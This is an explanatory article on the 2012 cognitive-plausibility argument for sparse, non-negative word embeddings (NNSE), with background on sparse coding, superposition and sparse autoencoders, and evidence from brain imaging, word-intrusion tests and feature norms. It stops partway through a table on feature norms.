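# The cognitive-plausibility argument for sparse, non-negative representations in language models

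## What sparse, non-negative and distributed mean

In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell put forward the cognitive-plausibility argument for sparse, non-negative representations, a claim about how a computer model should store the meanings of words. They held that a believable model should describe each word by a few properties out of a large stock, and record only properties the word has, never ones it lacks. They also expected people to be able to read the result. The argument was first about word vectors, the lists of numbers that programs compute from large collections of text. Researchers who study the inner workings of large language models now use codes of much the same form. The vocabulary comes from both machine learning and neuroscience, which do not always use a word in the same way.

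### Three codes for the same words

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word or a stretch of text. Each position in the list is called a dimension. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, trace the idea to work by Hinton in 1986 and to the neural language models of the early 2000s, which learned one embedding for every word. The model learns these numbers during training, and nobody decides beforehand what a given dimension should stand for.

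The table below gives four words in three codes. The numbers are invented.

| Word | One-hot | Dense | Sparse distributed (fruit, red, gem, animal, pet, hoofed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.42, −0.31, 0.18, 0.77 | 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| ruby | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.35, −0.58, −0.22, 0.40 | 0, 0.8, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| dog | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −0.61, 0.27, 0.33, 0.12 | 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.9, 0 |
| horse | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.54, 0.39, 0.08, −0.19 | 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.7 |

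A one-hot code has one dimension per word. Neuroscientists call this a local code, and *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) compares it to a computer keyboard, where each letter has its own key. Such a code is easy to read, but the codes for different words have nothing in common. "Dog" is therefore as far from "horse" as it is from "cherry", and nothing a system learns about dogs carries over to horses.

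In a dense code, nearly all dimensions are active (nonzero) for every word. Similar words now have similar rows, as "dog" and "horse" do, or "cherry" and "ruby", but you can't tell why from any single column. Földiák's example of a dense code is ASCII, which stores each character as a string of ones and zeros, with about half of them ones on average. An on-off code gains nothing from being denser than that, because swapping its ones and zeros would make it sparser without losing information. Dense embeddings use real numbers instead, and practically all of them are nonzero.

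The last column is sparse because only two of six dimensions are active for any word. It is also distributed. Bengio and his co-authors call a representation distributed when several active elements represent each concept and each element helps represent many concepts. For example, "red" is active for both "cherry" and "ruby". By this definition, the dense code is also distributed, and only the one-hot code is not.

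Each dimension of the invented sparse code matches one feature, meaning a property that a representation can encode, such as "is a fruit". This one-to-one match keeps the example simple. In a learned code, a feature may match a single dimension or be spread over many.

### How many patterns a sparse code has

Take 100 dimensions that are either on or off. A one-hot code allows 100 patterns. If exactly five dimensions must be on, the number of patterns is the number of ways to choose five things from a hundred:

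$$\binom{100}{5} = \frac{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97 \times 96}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 75{,}287{,}520.$$

If exactly 5 of 100 dimensions are active in each pattern, every dimension is active in one in twenty of the possible patterns, or 3,764,376 of them. If any number of dimensions could be active, there would be $2^{100}$ patterns, a 31-digit number and far more than any vocabulary could use.

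Two patterns drawn at random from the 75 million share 5 × 5 / 100 = 0.25 active dimensions on average, and about 77% of such pairs share none. Two random patterns with 50 active dimensions share 25 on average. Overlap matters because learning about one item can affect another through the dimensions they share. Földiák points out that new associations in a sparse code don't affect old ones where the patterns don't overlap, whereas a dense network usually needs retraining on everything it has learned. A sparse code can also represent several items at once, but when too many patterns are combined, the active dimensions include the patterns of absent items, which he calls "ghost" items.

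Foldiak and Endres, in *Sparse coding* (2008), describe sparse codes as a compromise between local and dense ones. Bengio and his colleagues compare how many input regions a learner can tell apart with different codes. With a one-hot code, that number grows only in proportion to the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), while with a distributed code it can grow exponentially in the number of non-zero elements.

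All this concerns a code's capacity, not its meaning. If we assigned the 75 million patterns to words at random, the code would be exactly as sparse as one in which every dimension stood for a sensible property. Földiák makes this objection himself, in a passage on what lies beyond sparseness. Randomly assigned patterns let an observer tell only which item is present, whereas if the units stand for meaningful features, the overlap between two patterns also shows in what respect the items are alike.

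### Sparse per item and sparse per dimension

In a table with words as rows and dimensions as columns, "sparse" can describe either the rows or the columns. A row is sparse if few dimensions are active for that word, which neuroscientists call population sparseness. A column is sparse if few words activate that dimension, which they call lifetime sparseness or selectivity.

For on-off codes the two averages must agree, as Foldiak and Endres note, because both equal the number of active cells divided by the size of the table. Individual rows and columns can still differ. If a code of 1,000 dimensions used the same five for every word, varying only their strength, every row would be very sparse, but five columns would be full and 995 empty. *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (2014) gives preventing such empty columns, or dead outputs, as a main reason to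 care about sparsity per dimension, and a simple interpretation of the input as the reason to care about sparsity per item. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016), which studies an algorithm that pursues both kinds of sparsity, adds a requirement that the code above would fail, "high dispersal", under which all features should have roughly the same total activation.

When values vary in size, the two averages can come apart, depending on the measure. Neuroscientists often use a formula by Vinje and Gallant, which *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* applies in both directions:

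$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \sum_i \left(r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}.$$

The $r_i$ are the $n$ values in a row or column. $S$ is 0 when all the values are equal and 1 when only one is active. In the invented sparse code, $S$ is 0.82 for the "cherry" row and 0.68 for the "red" column.

Work on language models mostly measures sparsity by counting the active dimensions for each item. This count, usually averaged over items, is called L0. Below, "sparse" means a low L0 relative to the number of dimensions, except where items per dimension are mentioned.

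### Non-negative and overcomplete

A code is non-negative if all its values are zero or positive. A feature can then be absent or present to varying degrees, but it can't be present in a negative amount. Non-negativity and sparsity are separate properties. A code with five active dimensions is still sparse if two of them have a value of −0.7, and a code that gives every word a positive value on every dimension is non-negative but not sparse.

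An overcomplete code has more dimensions than the input it re-describes. By the counting above, a sparse code has fewer possible patterns than a dense code of the same length, so translating from dense to sparse must either add dimensions or lose distinctions. According to Földiák, the brain does both. The primary visual cortex has about a hundred times as many neurons as the optic nerve has fibres, and it represents patterns that hardly ever occur in nature at lower resolution.

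### When a dimension is readable

The interpretability of a dimension is how readily people can say what the items that activate it have in common. The usual test, word intrusion, comes from research on topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) observed that researchers routinely assumed these themes were meaningful without measuring whether they were, and devised the test to measure this.

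The experimenter takes the five most probable words of a topic and adds an intruder. The intruder must have a low probability in this topic, so that it does not fit by accident, and a high probability in some other topic, so that it does not stand out merely for being rare. People see the six words in random order and pick the one that does not fit. Nearly everyone picks "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but people have to guess when the words have no clear theme, as in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". The score, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder. Random guessing gives one in six, or about 17%. To apply the test to an embedding, the experimenter uses the words with the highest values on a dimension in place of the topic's most probable words.

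Chang and colleagues had eight paid online workers judge each set of words. One low-scoring topic, from a model of *New York Times* articles, included "taxis" among otherwise political words, so workers could reasonably pick it instead of the real intruder. A dimension with one odd word near the top can therefore score below chance even if its other words make good sense together. The study's main finding was that, of the three kinds of topic model, the one generally best at predicting unseen text had the topics that people found hardest to make sense of. A model's predictive performance and its readability therefore need to be measured separately.

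### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A modern language model computes a fresh list of numbers, its activations, at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). These lists are dense, and single positions in them are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated features. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, set out a hypothesised explanation, superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Two assumptions support it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation $x$ is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

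$$x \approx \alpha_1 f_1 + \alpha_2 f_2 + \dots + \alpha_k f_k,$$

with weights $\alpha$ that are never negative. The sparsity hypothesis adds that $k$, the number of features present in an input, is much smaller than the number of dimensions.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how overlapping storage works. Let A point along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87), so that they are 120 degrees apart. The first dimension responds to all three features, so it has no clear meaning on its own. If only one feature is present, the direction of the activation identifies it. If B and C are present in equal strength, the sum is (−1, 0), and the sparsest non-negative explanation is the correct one, "B and C". If negative amounts were allowed, "minus A" would be a shorter but wrong explanation. If all three are equally strong, the sum is zero and the features can't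 be recovered, so overlapping storage works only when few features occur together.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested the additive part of this on a vision model. The sum of the model's representations of an elephant picture and a pink-ball picture was close to its representation of a picture with both. Ten further examples agreed, while adding the raw pixels did not work. For language models, Deng and his co-authors fitted sparse sums to the token embeddings of several small models and to every layer of four versions of BERT, an early Google language model. The fits were markedly sparser than for control data, which supports the two assumptions but does not establish that the network uses the fitted directions. In their trials on artificial data, where they knew the true number of active features, L0 (the plain count of non-zero weights)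 overestimated that number.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo superposition by rewriting a model's dense activations as a longer, sparse code. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard form:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

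The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a weight matrix $W_E$ and adds an offset $b_E$. The ReLU function then sets every negative result to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is the code $h$, whose dimensions are called latents. The decoder uses weights $W_D$ and an offset $b_D$ to compute $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$, from $h$. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the sum of the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, and the L1 penalty is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values in $h$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse. Training uses L1 in place of L0, the number of non-zero values in $h$, because a count changes in whole steps and so has no slope for training to follow.

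The ReLU makes the code $h$ non-negative, but each latent's column in $W_D$, the direction it adds to the reconstruction, can have negative entries, as it does for B and C above. A latent can therefore lower individual dimensions of the reconstructed activation.

"Sparse" covers a wide range. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on three open language models. They aimed for an average of 50 to 820 active latents per token, or roughly 0.3% to 5%. Only one of their five SAE designs was the plain ReLU version. Human testing of so many latents is expensive, so they had a language model write a description of a latent from examples and then predict where it would be active in new text. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions.

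Sparsity here is a property of activations, and which dimensions are zero changes from one input to the next. In a network with sparse weights, most connections are zero for every input. Sparse attention limits which other tokens a model uses when it processes a given token. Engineers use sparse weights and sparse attention mainly to save computation, and a network can have either while its activations are fully dense.

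The 2012 argument raises the questions of whether people represent the meanings of words by a few positive features out of many, and whether a model becomes easier to read when its representations take that form. The answers could differ. For example, a library catalogue describes each book by a few subject headings and is easy to read, whether or not anyone's memory works that way.

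## The argument as Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell made it in 2012

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) begin their argument in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* by criticising how a dense model represents the word "pear". They built the model with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of compressing a large table of word statistics into a few hundred dimensions. The five nearest neighbours of "pear" in this model are "mango", "plum", "cranberry", "blueberry" and "melon", which is an excellent result. But on the dimension where "pear" has its largest weight, the words at the positive end are "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search", and those at the negative end are "sound", "need", "s", "species" and "award". A reader could not guess from these lists what the dimension has to do with pears. The rest of the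 representation consists of several hundred small positive and negative values, on dimensions that are just as active for abstract nouns and function words.

The model puts the right words close together, so it must contain the information that a pear is a fruit. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell find the form in which it stores that information implausible as an account of human concepts.

### The five premises

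Murphy and colleagues make their case in one long paragraph, without numbering the steps. The argument has five premises, and the first three correspond to their own list of what a plausible set of features needs.

1. Coverage: the stock of features must be large and varied enough for every kind of word an adult knows. The authors argue for this from examples. Limbs belong to animals and wheels to vehicles, and some features are narrower still, such as screens for electronic devices or antennae for insects. They think it unlikely that one compact set of features could serve the whole vocabulary.
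2. Economy: only a few features should be active for any one word. The authors argue for this from feature norms, which are collections of the properties that people list when asked to describe a concept. The pooled description of a concrete concept typically has about 10 to 20 properties, and concepts from different domains share few of them.
3. Positivity: the code should store only positive facts. The authors argue that it would be uneconomical for people to remember that dogs do not have wheels, or that nobody uses an airplane to communicate.
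4. Transfer: a model computed from text should have the same form as human concepts. The authors assume this. They treat a lack of cognitive plausibility as a fault in existing models, without explaining why a model that already predicts human judgements well should also store its knowledge the way people do.
5. Readability: people can read a code of this form. The authors offer no argument for this in advance, but they do test it.

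Murphy and colleagues apply their claim about economy to the whole vocabulary, but the norms they cite cover only concrete concepts. They also move from the facts people store to the numbers in a model when they say that their three requirements "correspond to a non-negative and sparse embedding". This follows if each dimension stands for a property and a zero means that nothing is stored. If a dimension instead runs between two opposites, such as small and large, a negative number records a positive fact.

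The sparse code can have better "economy" than the SVD code even though it has more dimensions, because few of them are active for an average word. The SVD code has 300 dimensions, while the largest code that Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell propose has 1,000, of which about 51 are active for an average word. A computer could store that word as 51 numbers, each with a label giving its position. At 32 bits per number and 10 bits per label, this takes about 2,100 bits, compared with 9,600 for the 300 numbers of the SVD code. The saving applies to people only if human memory also uses no storage for absent features.

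For a broader discussion of economy, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell cite three earlier works. One of them, *Topics in Semantic Representation* by Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum, describes word meanings by a set of probabilistic topics. Another, Schunn's *The Presence and Absence of Category Knowledge in LSA* (1999), tests latent semantic analysis (LSA), an SVD model of word meaning, and makes no argument about storage. Schunn compared the model's similarity scores for 36 properties of six familiar objects with people's ratings of how central each property is to the object. The correlation was 0.26, and it fell to 0.06 after Schunn removed the effect of how common the property is among members of the category. People also draw on causal knowledge. For example, they consider being curved more central to boomerangs than to bananas, although practically every boomerang and banana they have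 seen is curved.

Schunn's result is relevant to transfer because it shows that a text-based model can lack some of the content of human knowledge as well as its form. Rewriting an SVD code in a sparse form can't add knowledge that the original code lacks.

The slides for Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell's talk on the paper give a practical reason for wanting readable dimensions. In 2008, Mitchell and other colleagues had predicted brain activity from a word's association with 25 hand-picked verbs, such as "ride", "see" and "taste". Because each dimension was a verb, researchers could interpret the brain pattern that went with it. But 25 verbs can't describe arbitrary concepts, so Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell wanted dimensions that were also readable but that a program could learn from text. The slides also list meaningful dimensions, along with sparsity and non-negativity, as marks of a plausible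 representation. This makes readability part of the definition of plausibility, whereas the paper treats it as something to measure.

### How NNSE computes a code

A table of word statistics already meets the first three requirements. If each row is a word and each column a word it occurs with, the table has many varied columns, most entries are zero and none is negative. Murphy and colleagues reject it because every column counts as a separate, unrelated feature, even when two column headings are synonyms. SVD merges columns with similar values, and they wanted a representation that does this too but is still sparse and non-negative. Their method, Non-Negative Sparse Embedding (NNSE), is a variation on non-negative sparse coding.

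Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell started with the 40,000 most frequent word forms in a corpus of American English, roughly the vocabulary of a university-educated speaker. They took two sets of counts from a large collection of web pages. One recorded how often each word appeared in each of 10 million documents. The other recorded each word's grammatical relations to other words in 16 billion words of parsed text. "Coach", for example, might occur with the adjective "successful", as the object of "fires" and as the subject of "hires".

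Raw counts mostly show which words are common, so the authors converted them to positive pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PPMI}(w,f) = \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{p(w,f)}{p(w)\,p(f)}\right).$$

Here $p(w,f)$ is the frequency with which word $w$ and feature $f$ occur together, and $p(w)\,p(f)$ is the frequency we would expect if they were unrelated. A pair that occurs eight times as often as expected gets $\log 8 \approx 2.08$. A pair that occurs half as often as expected would get −0.69, which the formula replaces with zero. The procedure therefore discards negative associations at the outset. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell say they chose this measure because it had performed well in earlier work, and they do not connect it with human memory.

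Next they compressed each table to 1,000 dimensions with SVD and joined the two results side by side. This gave an input matrix $X$ with 35,560 rows, one per word, and 2,000 columns. They could have applied NNSE to the original tables, but the compressed version was less noisy and needed far less computation. The compression also reintroduced negative numbers, since SVD dimensions can have positive or negative values.

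NNSE looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to $X$. The matrix $A$ holds the new codes, with one row per word and $k$ columns. The matrix $D$, the dictionary, has $k$ rows, each of which describes one new dimension in terms of the 2,000 old ones. The objective is

$$\min_{A,\,D}\ \sum_{i=1}^{35{,}560} \Big( \lVert X_i - A_i D \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A_i \rVert_1 \Big), \qquad A_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \lVert D_j \rVert^2 \le 1.$$

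For each word $i$, the first term is the error in rebuilding its row of $X$ from its new code, and the second is an L1 penalty on that code. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell set $\lambda$ to 0.05 in every experiment. The limit on the length of the dictionary rows prevents the optimization from shrinking the penalty simply by making every number in $A$ tiny and every number in $D$ correspondingly large.

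One entry of the code is enough to see where the zeros come from. Hold the word's other entries fixed, and let $r$ be the part of its row that they leave unexplained. If the dictionary row $d$ has length 1, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the best value for the remaining entry:

$$a = \max\left(0,\ r \cdot d - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

The dot product $r \cdot d$ measures how well the dimension fits what is left to explain. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the word's weight on that dimension is zero unless the dot product exceeds 0.025. The penalty removes weak positive matches, and the non-negativity constraint removes all negative ones, however strong.

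NNSE requires only the word codes to be non-negative. The dictionary needs some negative numbers, because non-negative weighted sums of non-negative rows could never reproduce the negative entries in $X$. Non-negative sparse coding, the technique NNSE modifies, requires the dictionary to be non-negative as well.

Finding the best $A$ and $D$ together is a non-convex problem, so a search can end at a solution that is not the best one. Finding either matrix while the other is held fixed is a convex problem, which doesn't have this difficulty. The program therefore alternates between improving the codes for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for the current codes. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell used an existing algorithm that is certain to converge, though not necessarily to the best solution overall.

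The objective has the same two terms as the loss of the sparse autoencoder described earlier, and $D$ corresponds to the decoder. NNSE finds each word's code by solving a small optimisation problem, whereas an autoencoder trains an encoder to produce the code in one step. NNSE can produce an overcomplete code, but Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell used at most 1,000 dimensions for a 2,000-dimensional input, which is fewer than many autoencoders use.

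### "Pear" and "motorbike" in the new code

The table below gives the five strongest dimensions for two words, with some of the top words that identify each dimension.

| Word | Weight | Top words of the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| pear | 0.84 | raspberry, peach, pear, mango, melon |
| pear | 0.25 | peaches, apricots, pears, cherries, blueberries |
| pear | 0.10 | birch, fir, spruce, pine, elm |
| pear | 0.08 | kreme, pillsbury, falafel, brownie, pretzel |
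| pear | 0.07 | patties, slices, cubes, tacos, wedges |
| motorbike | 0.69 | bike, mtb, bikes, harley, motorcycle |
| motorbike | 0.35 | canoe, raft, scooter, kayak, skateboard |
| motorbike | 0.15 | sedan, dealership, dealerships, dealer, convertible |
| motorbike | 0.10 | attorney, malpractice, lawyer, attorneys, lawyers |
| motorbike | 0.08 | earnhardt, speedway, irl, indy, racing |

Murphy and colleagues read the "pear" code as covering fruit, food in general and trees. They label the "motorbike" dimensions cycling, leisure vehicles, vehicle sales, accidents and litigation, and racing. These dimensions are much easier to interpret than the SVD dimension that linked "pear" to "government" and "records". Their slides add the code for "apple", which has different dimensions for different senses of the word. Of its five strongest dimensions, two are for fruit and the others are for music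 software, computer processors and phone companies.

These dimensions are quite different from the properties in the argument. Someone asked to describe a motorbike might say that it has two wheels and an engine. "Accidents and litigation" is a subject that comes up in texts about motorbikes, but it is hard to call it a fact that people store about them. The two strongest dimensions for "pear" both contain fruit, and differ mainly in that one has singular nouns and the other plurals. This makes sense for a code learned from word forms in text, but a person would be unlikely to list "fruit" and "fruits" as separate properties of a pear. The code is readable and has the form the premises require, but much of its content differs from the feature norms that motivated it.

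An earlier system, *Strudel* (Baroni, Murphy and colleagues, 2010), came closer to named properties. It extracted weighted properties of concepts directly from text and sorted them by type, such as category or function. Its description of "motorbike", as the 2012 paper gives it, begins with "ride", "rider", "sidecar", "park", "road" and "helmet". Each dimension has a name, so readers don't have to infer its meaning from a list of top words. Baroni and colleagues reported that Strudel outperformed comparable programs at finding properties and at grouping concepts into categories.

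Murphy, an author of both papers, and his 2012 co-authors grant that Strudel, unlike NNSE, can model tasks in which people list properties. They think Strudel's weakness is that it has no step for discovering latent dimensions, so it doesn't deal with property names that are synonyms or have several meanings. For example, "ride" and "rider" remain separate, and "park" could be an action or a place. Strudel names its dimensions with words from the text, so the names keep these ambiguities. NNSE merges related words into one dimension, which the reader has to name.

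### Tests against human judgements

The authors first checked whether the new code still did what the dense one did well. They used five sets of human judgements, all common in work on word meaning:

- Two tests of categories, one with 82 nouns in 10 concrete classes and the other with 402 nouns in 21 concrete and abstract classes. A clustering program grouped the words by their codes, and the score measured how far each cluster consisted of words from a single class.
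- Two tests of similarity, with 65 and 203 word pairs. The score was the rank correlation between people's ratings and the closeness of the two codes.
- A synonym test of 80 questions from an English examination for learners. The model got a question right if the synonym was closer to the target than any of the wrong answers.

All five tests measured the closeness of two codes by the cosine of the angle between them. At 300 dimensions, SVD and NNSE scored about the same, and both beat three other kinds of embedding. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell note that the other three might have done better with a larger text collection or a different number of dimensions.

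SVD did best with 200 to 300 dimensions, and on some tests got worse beyond that, presumably because the later dimensions contain more noise. NNSE did much worse than SVD with few dimensions but kept improving as the number grew. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell say it needs at least 1,000 to perform well, and at its best it did about as well as SVD. This difference is consistent with the coverage premise, since a code that uses only a few dimensions per word needs more dimensions in total to tell words apart, but it does not show that people have such a large set of dimensions.

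### The brain-imaging test

For the next comparison, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data from the 2008 study. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for brain activity. Nine participants had looked at 60 labelled drawings of everyday things and thought of properties of each. The drawings covered 12 classes, such as insects, tools and vegetables, with five items in each. Each item appeared six times, and averaging the recordings gave one brain image per item and participant, made up of about 20,000 small volumes called voxels.

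The test asks whether a word's code can predict its brain image. For each voxel, a linear regression learns weights $\beta$ that predict the activity $f$ from the codes $C$ of the training words, by minimising

$$\lVert f - C\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2.$$

The second term keeps the weights small, and its $\lambda$ is separate from the one in NNSE. The program trains on all but two of the 60 words, then predicts an image for each of those two, made up of the 500 voxels with the most consistent responses. It succeeds if the two predictions, taken together, match the real images better when paired correctly than when swapped. Guessing would be right half the time. The 60 words give 1,770 possible pairs to leave out.

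The best SVD and NNSE models performed almost equally well. NNSE again improved with more dimensions, but this time SVD did not get worse, probably because the regression can give noisy dimensions a low weight.

The same three authors had run this test on several other models in an earlier paper, *Selecting Corpus-Semantic Models for Neurolinguistic Decoding* (2012), and those results help to put the tie in proportion. A dense SVD model based on grammatical relations was right for 83.1% of the pairs, and the 25 hand-picked verbs were right for 78.5%. A third model, which used people's answers to 218 questions such as "Is it wild?" and "Is it man-made?", reached 83.5%. That was only 0.4 percentage points better than the SVD model, whose dimensions nobody could interpret. The authors warn that 60 words are too few for firm conclusions about which model is best.

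Bullinaria and Levy (2013), in *Limiting Factors for Mapping Corpus-Based Semantic Representations to Brain Activity*, studied the same brain data and concluded that the quality of the recordings was the main limit on the scores. They also examined how much the test depends on broad categories. In 1,650 of the 1,770 pairs, the two words come from different categories, and on these pairs good text-based codes were right 86% of the time. Random codes of 25 numbers, arranged only so that words from the same category had similar codes, were right 81% of the time, as often as the 25 verbs. When Bullinaria and Levy gave every category the text-based codes of a wrong category, so that tools might have the codes of birds, the score was still 80%.

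A model can therefore do well on this test by sorting nouns into a dozen groups, whatever its dimensions stand for. The random codes were dense, and none of their dimensions had a meaning of its own.

There is also a mathematical reason why sparsity itself could not raise a code's score on the brain test or the five behavioural tests. Rotating all the NNSE word codes together by an arbitrary amount in their 1,000-dimensional space would remove almost all the zeros, introduce negative numbers throughout, and make the individual dimensions meaningless. But the angles between words would stay the same, and so would every cosine-based score. The regression could also make the same predictions at the same penalty, because its weights can be rotated in the same way. Any advantage NNSE had over SVD on these tests must therefore have come from placing the words in better positions relative to each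 other, rather than from the zeros or the lack of negative numbers, which are what the plausibility argument is about.

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell's own evidence on fit to human data gave no reason to prefer the cognitively plausible code, NNSE, to SVD. They describe NNSE as "an alternative coding of the information stored in the SVD model", with the information distributed differently over the dimensions.

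### How sparse the codes were

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell measured sparsity for the SVD model and for NNSE at three sizes. The last column of the table is recalculated by dividing the average number of words per dimension by 35,560 and subtracting the result from one.

| Model | Active dimensions per word | Words per dimension | Zeros, as printed | Zeros, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD, 300 dimensions | 300.0 | 35,560.0 | 0% | 0% |
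| NNSE, 50 dimensions | 9.0 | 6,422.4 | 81.94% | 81.94% |
| NNSE, 300 dimensions | 28.8 | 3,418.5 | 90.39% | 90.39% |
| NNSE, 1,000 dimensions | 51.1 | 1,818.2 | 99.95% | 94.89% |

The printed figure of 99.95% for the largest model is almost certainly a mistake. It would mean that each word has half an active dimension on average, but the other two columns both imply that about 5.1% of the entries are active, so the correct figure is close to 94.9%. The largest model is still the sparsest of the three by this measure, but it has about a hundred times as many active entries as the printed figure implies.

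As the number of dimensions grows, the share of active ones falls, but the average number active per word rises from 9 to 51. The larger models are therefore sparser only by share. The economy premise concerns the count, since it is based on the 10 to 20 properties in people's descriptions. The model with 1,000 dimensions uses two and a half to five times as many. The smallest model uses nine, which is close to the human range, but it did much worse on the behavioural tests. The comparison is rough, because the figure of 51 is an average over the whole vocabulary and includes weak dimensions. For "motorbike", for example, the weight is already down to 0.08 at the fifth dimension.

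### Which code people could read

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell measured readability with the word intrusion test described earlier. They chose each intruder from words that ranked in the bottom half of the dimension being tested and in the top tenth of some other dimension. In the set "bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet", for example, the intruder is "quickly". Three paid online workers judged each set, and the majority answer counted. They made one set per dimension, but tested only a random 300 dimensions in models that had more.

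| Dimensions | NNSE | SVD |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% (36 of 50) | 44% (22 of 50) |
| 300 | 92.33% (277 of 300) | 46.33% (139 of 300) |
| 1,000 | 85.67% (257 of 300) | 27.67% (83 of 300) |

The counts in brackets were calculated from the percentages and the number of sets. NNSE was ahead at every size, by 28 to 58 percentage points. NNSE also looks better in random examples from the two models. One SVD dimension has the top words "well, long, if, year, watch", and another has "plan, engine, e, rock, very". Two of the NNSE dimensions have "delhi, india, bombay, chennai, madras" and "inhibitor, inhibitors, antagonists, receptors, inhibition".

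Word intrusion is the only one of the paper's comparisons with human judgements that depends on individual dimensions, and the only one in which NNSE clearly did better. If three workers guess at random, the chance that at least two of them pick the intruder is 16 in 216, or about 7%, so even the SVD dimensions were well above chance. Majority voting also raises high scores. If each worker were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Murphy and colleagues call their results comparable to those of the topic models tested by Chang and colleagues, but those scores were averages over individual answers, so the comparison favours NNSE.

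Workers could also spot some intruders without noticing what the other words had in common. "Quickly", for example, was the only adverb in a list of nouns related to a house. The test also used only one end of each SVD dimension, although which end is positive is arbitrary. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 46 points at 300 dimensions.

A more serious limit is that the test uses only the top five words of each dimension. In the largest NNSE model, the average dimension is active for about 1,818 words, so the workers saw fewer than 0.3% of them. The result shows that the strongest examples of a dimension usually belong together, but not that people can tell what the dimension contributes to a word further down the list, such as "pear" on the dimension for trees.

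The NNSE scores do not rise steadily with sparsity. The model with 1,000 dimensions had the smallest share of active ones, yet it was less readable than the model with 300. The difference of 20 sets in 300 is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The scores also have no simple relation to the number of active dimensions per word, because the model with 50 dimensions had the fewest, nine, and was the least readable of the three. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell suggest that each dimension in this small model has to cover several concepts. They do not explain the drop at 1,000.

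The experiment was not designed to isolate the effect of sparsity. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell kept the L1 penalty fixed and varied only the number of dimensions, which changes both how sparse the code is and how finely it can divide the vocabulary. NNSE is also both sparse and non-negative, while SVD is neither, and they tested no model with just one of these properties. Their readability result could therefore be due to sparsity, non-negativity or both.

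## Few features per concept: evidence from property listing

Murphy and colleagues support the economy premise with a figure of 10 to 20 properties per concrete concept, for which they cite three sets of feature norms. That figure depends heavily on how researchers collect and edit participants' answers, and it is many times larger when they ask about each property separately.

### How researchers make feature norms

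Chaigneau et al. (2020), in *Eliciting semantic properties*, describe the usual property listing task. Participants list properties that are typically true of a concept, and researchers compile a table of how many people listed each property for each concept.

McRae, Cree, Seidenberg and McNorgan published the most widely used norms in 2005. About 725 participants described 541 living and non-living things. Thirty people described each thing, and each person could list up to ten features for it. McRae and his colleagues split compound answers, so that "has four wheels" also counts as "has wheels", and dropped any feature that fewer than five of the 30 people gave.

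Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, adapted this method for 638 concepts. They kept every feature that at least two people gave, so that other researchers could choose their own cut-off. They also merged answers that differed only in wording, such as "made of cloth", "made of material" and "made of fabric". They chose concepts that were related to others in the list, because "dandelion" had been the only flower in the McRae norms, which made "is a flower" look like a property of dandelions alone.

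Vinson and Vigliocco (2008), in *Semantic feature production norms for a large set of objects and events*, collected features for 456 words: 169 nouns for objects, 71 nouns for events and 216 verbs. Twenty students described each word, and a feature was kept if it had at least nine mentions across all the words combined. The third set that Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell cite, by Garrard and colleagues (2001), has only 64 nouns.

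### How full the tables are

| Norms | Words | Participants | Rule for keeping a feature | Distinct features | Features per word | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae and colleagues | 541 | about 725 | 5 of 30 people, for that word | 1,300–2,150 | 12.2 | 0.6–0.9% |
| Devereux and colleagues | 638 | 123 | 2 of 30 people, for that word (5 in the figures on the right) | 1,300–2,000 | 14.4 | 0.7–1.1% |
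| Vinson and Vigliocco | 456 | 280 | 9 mentions over all words | 1,029 | 22–34 | 2.1–3.3% |

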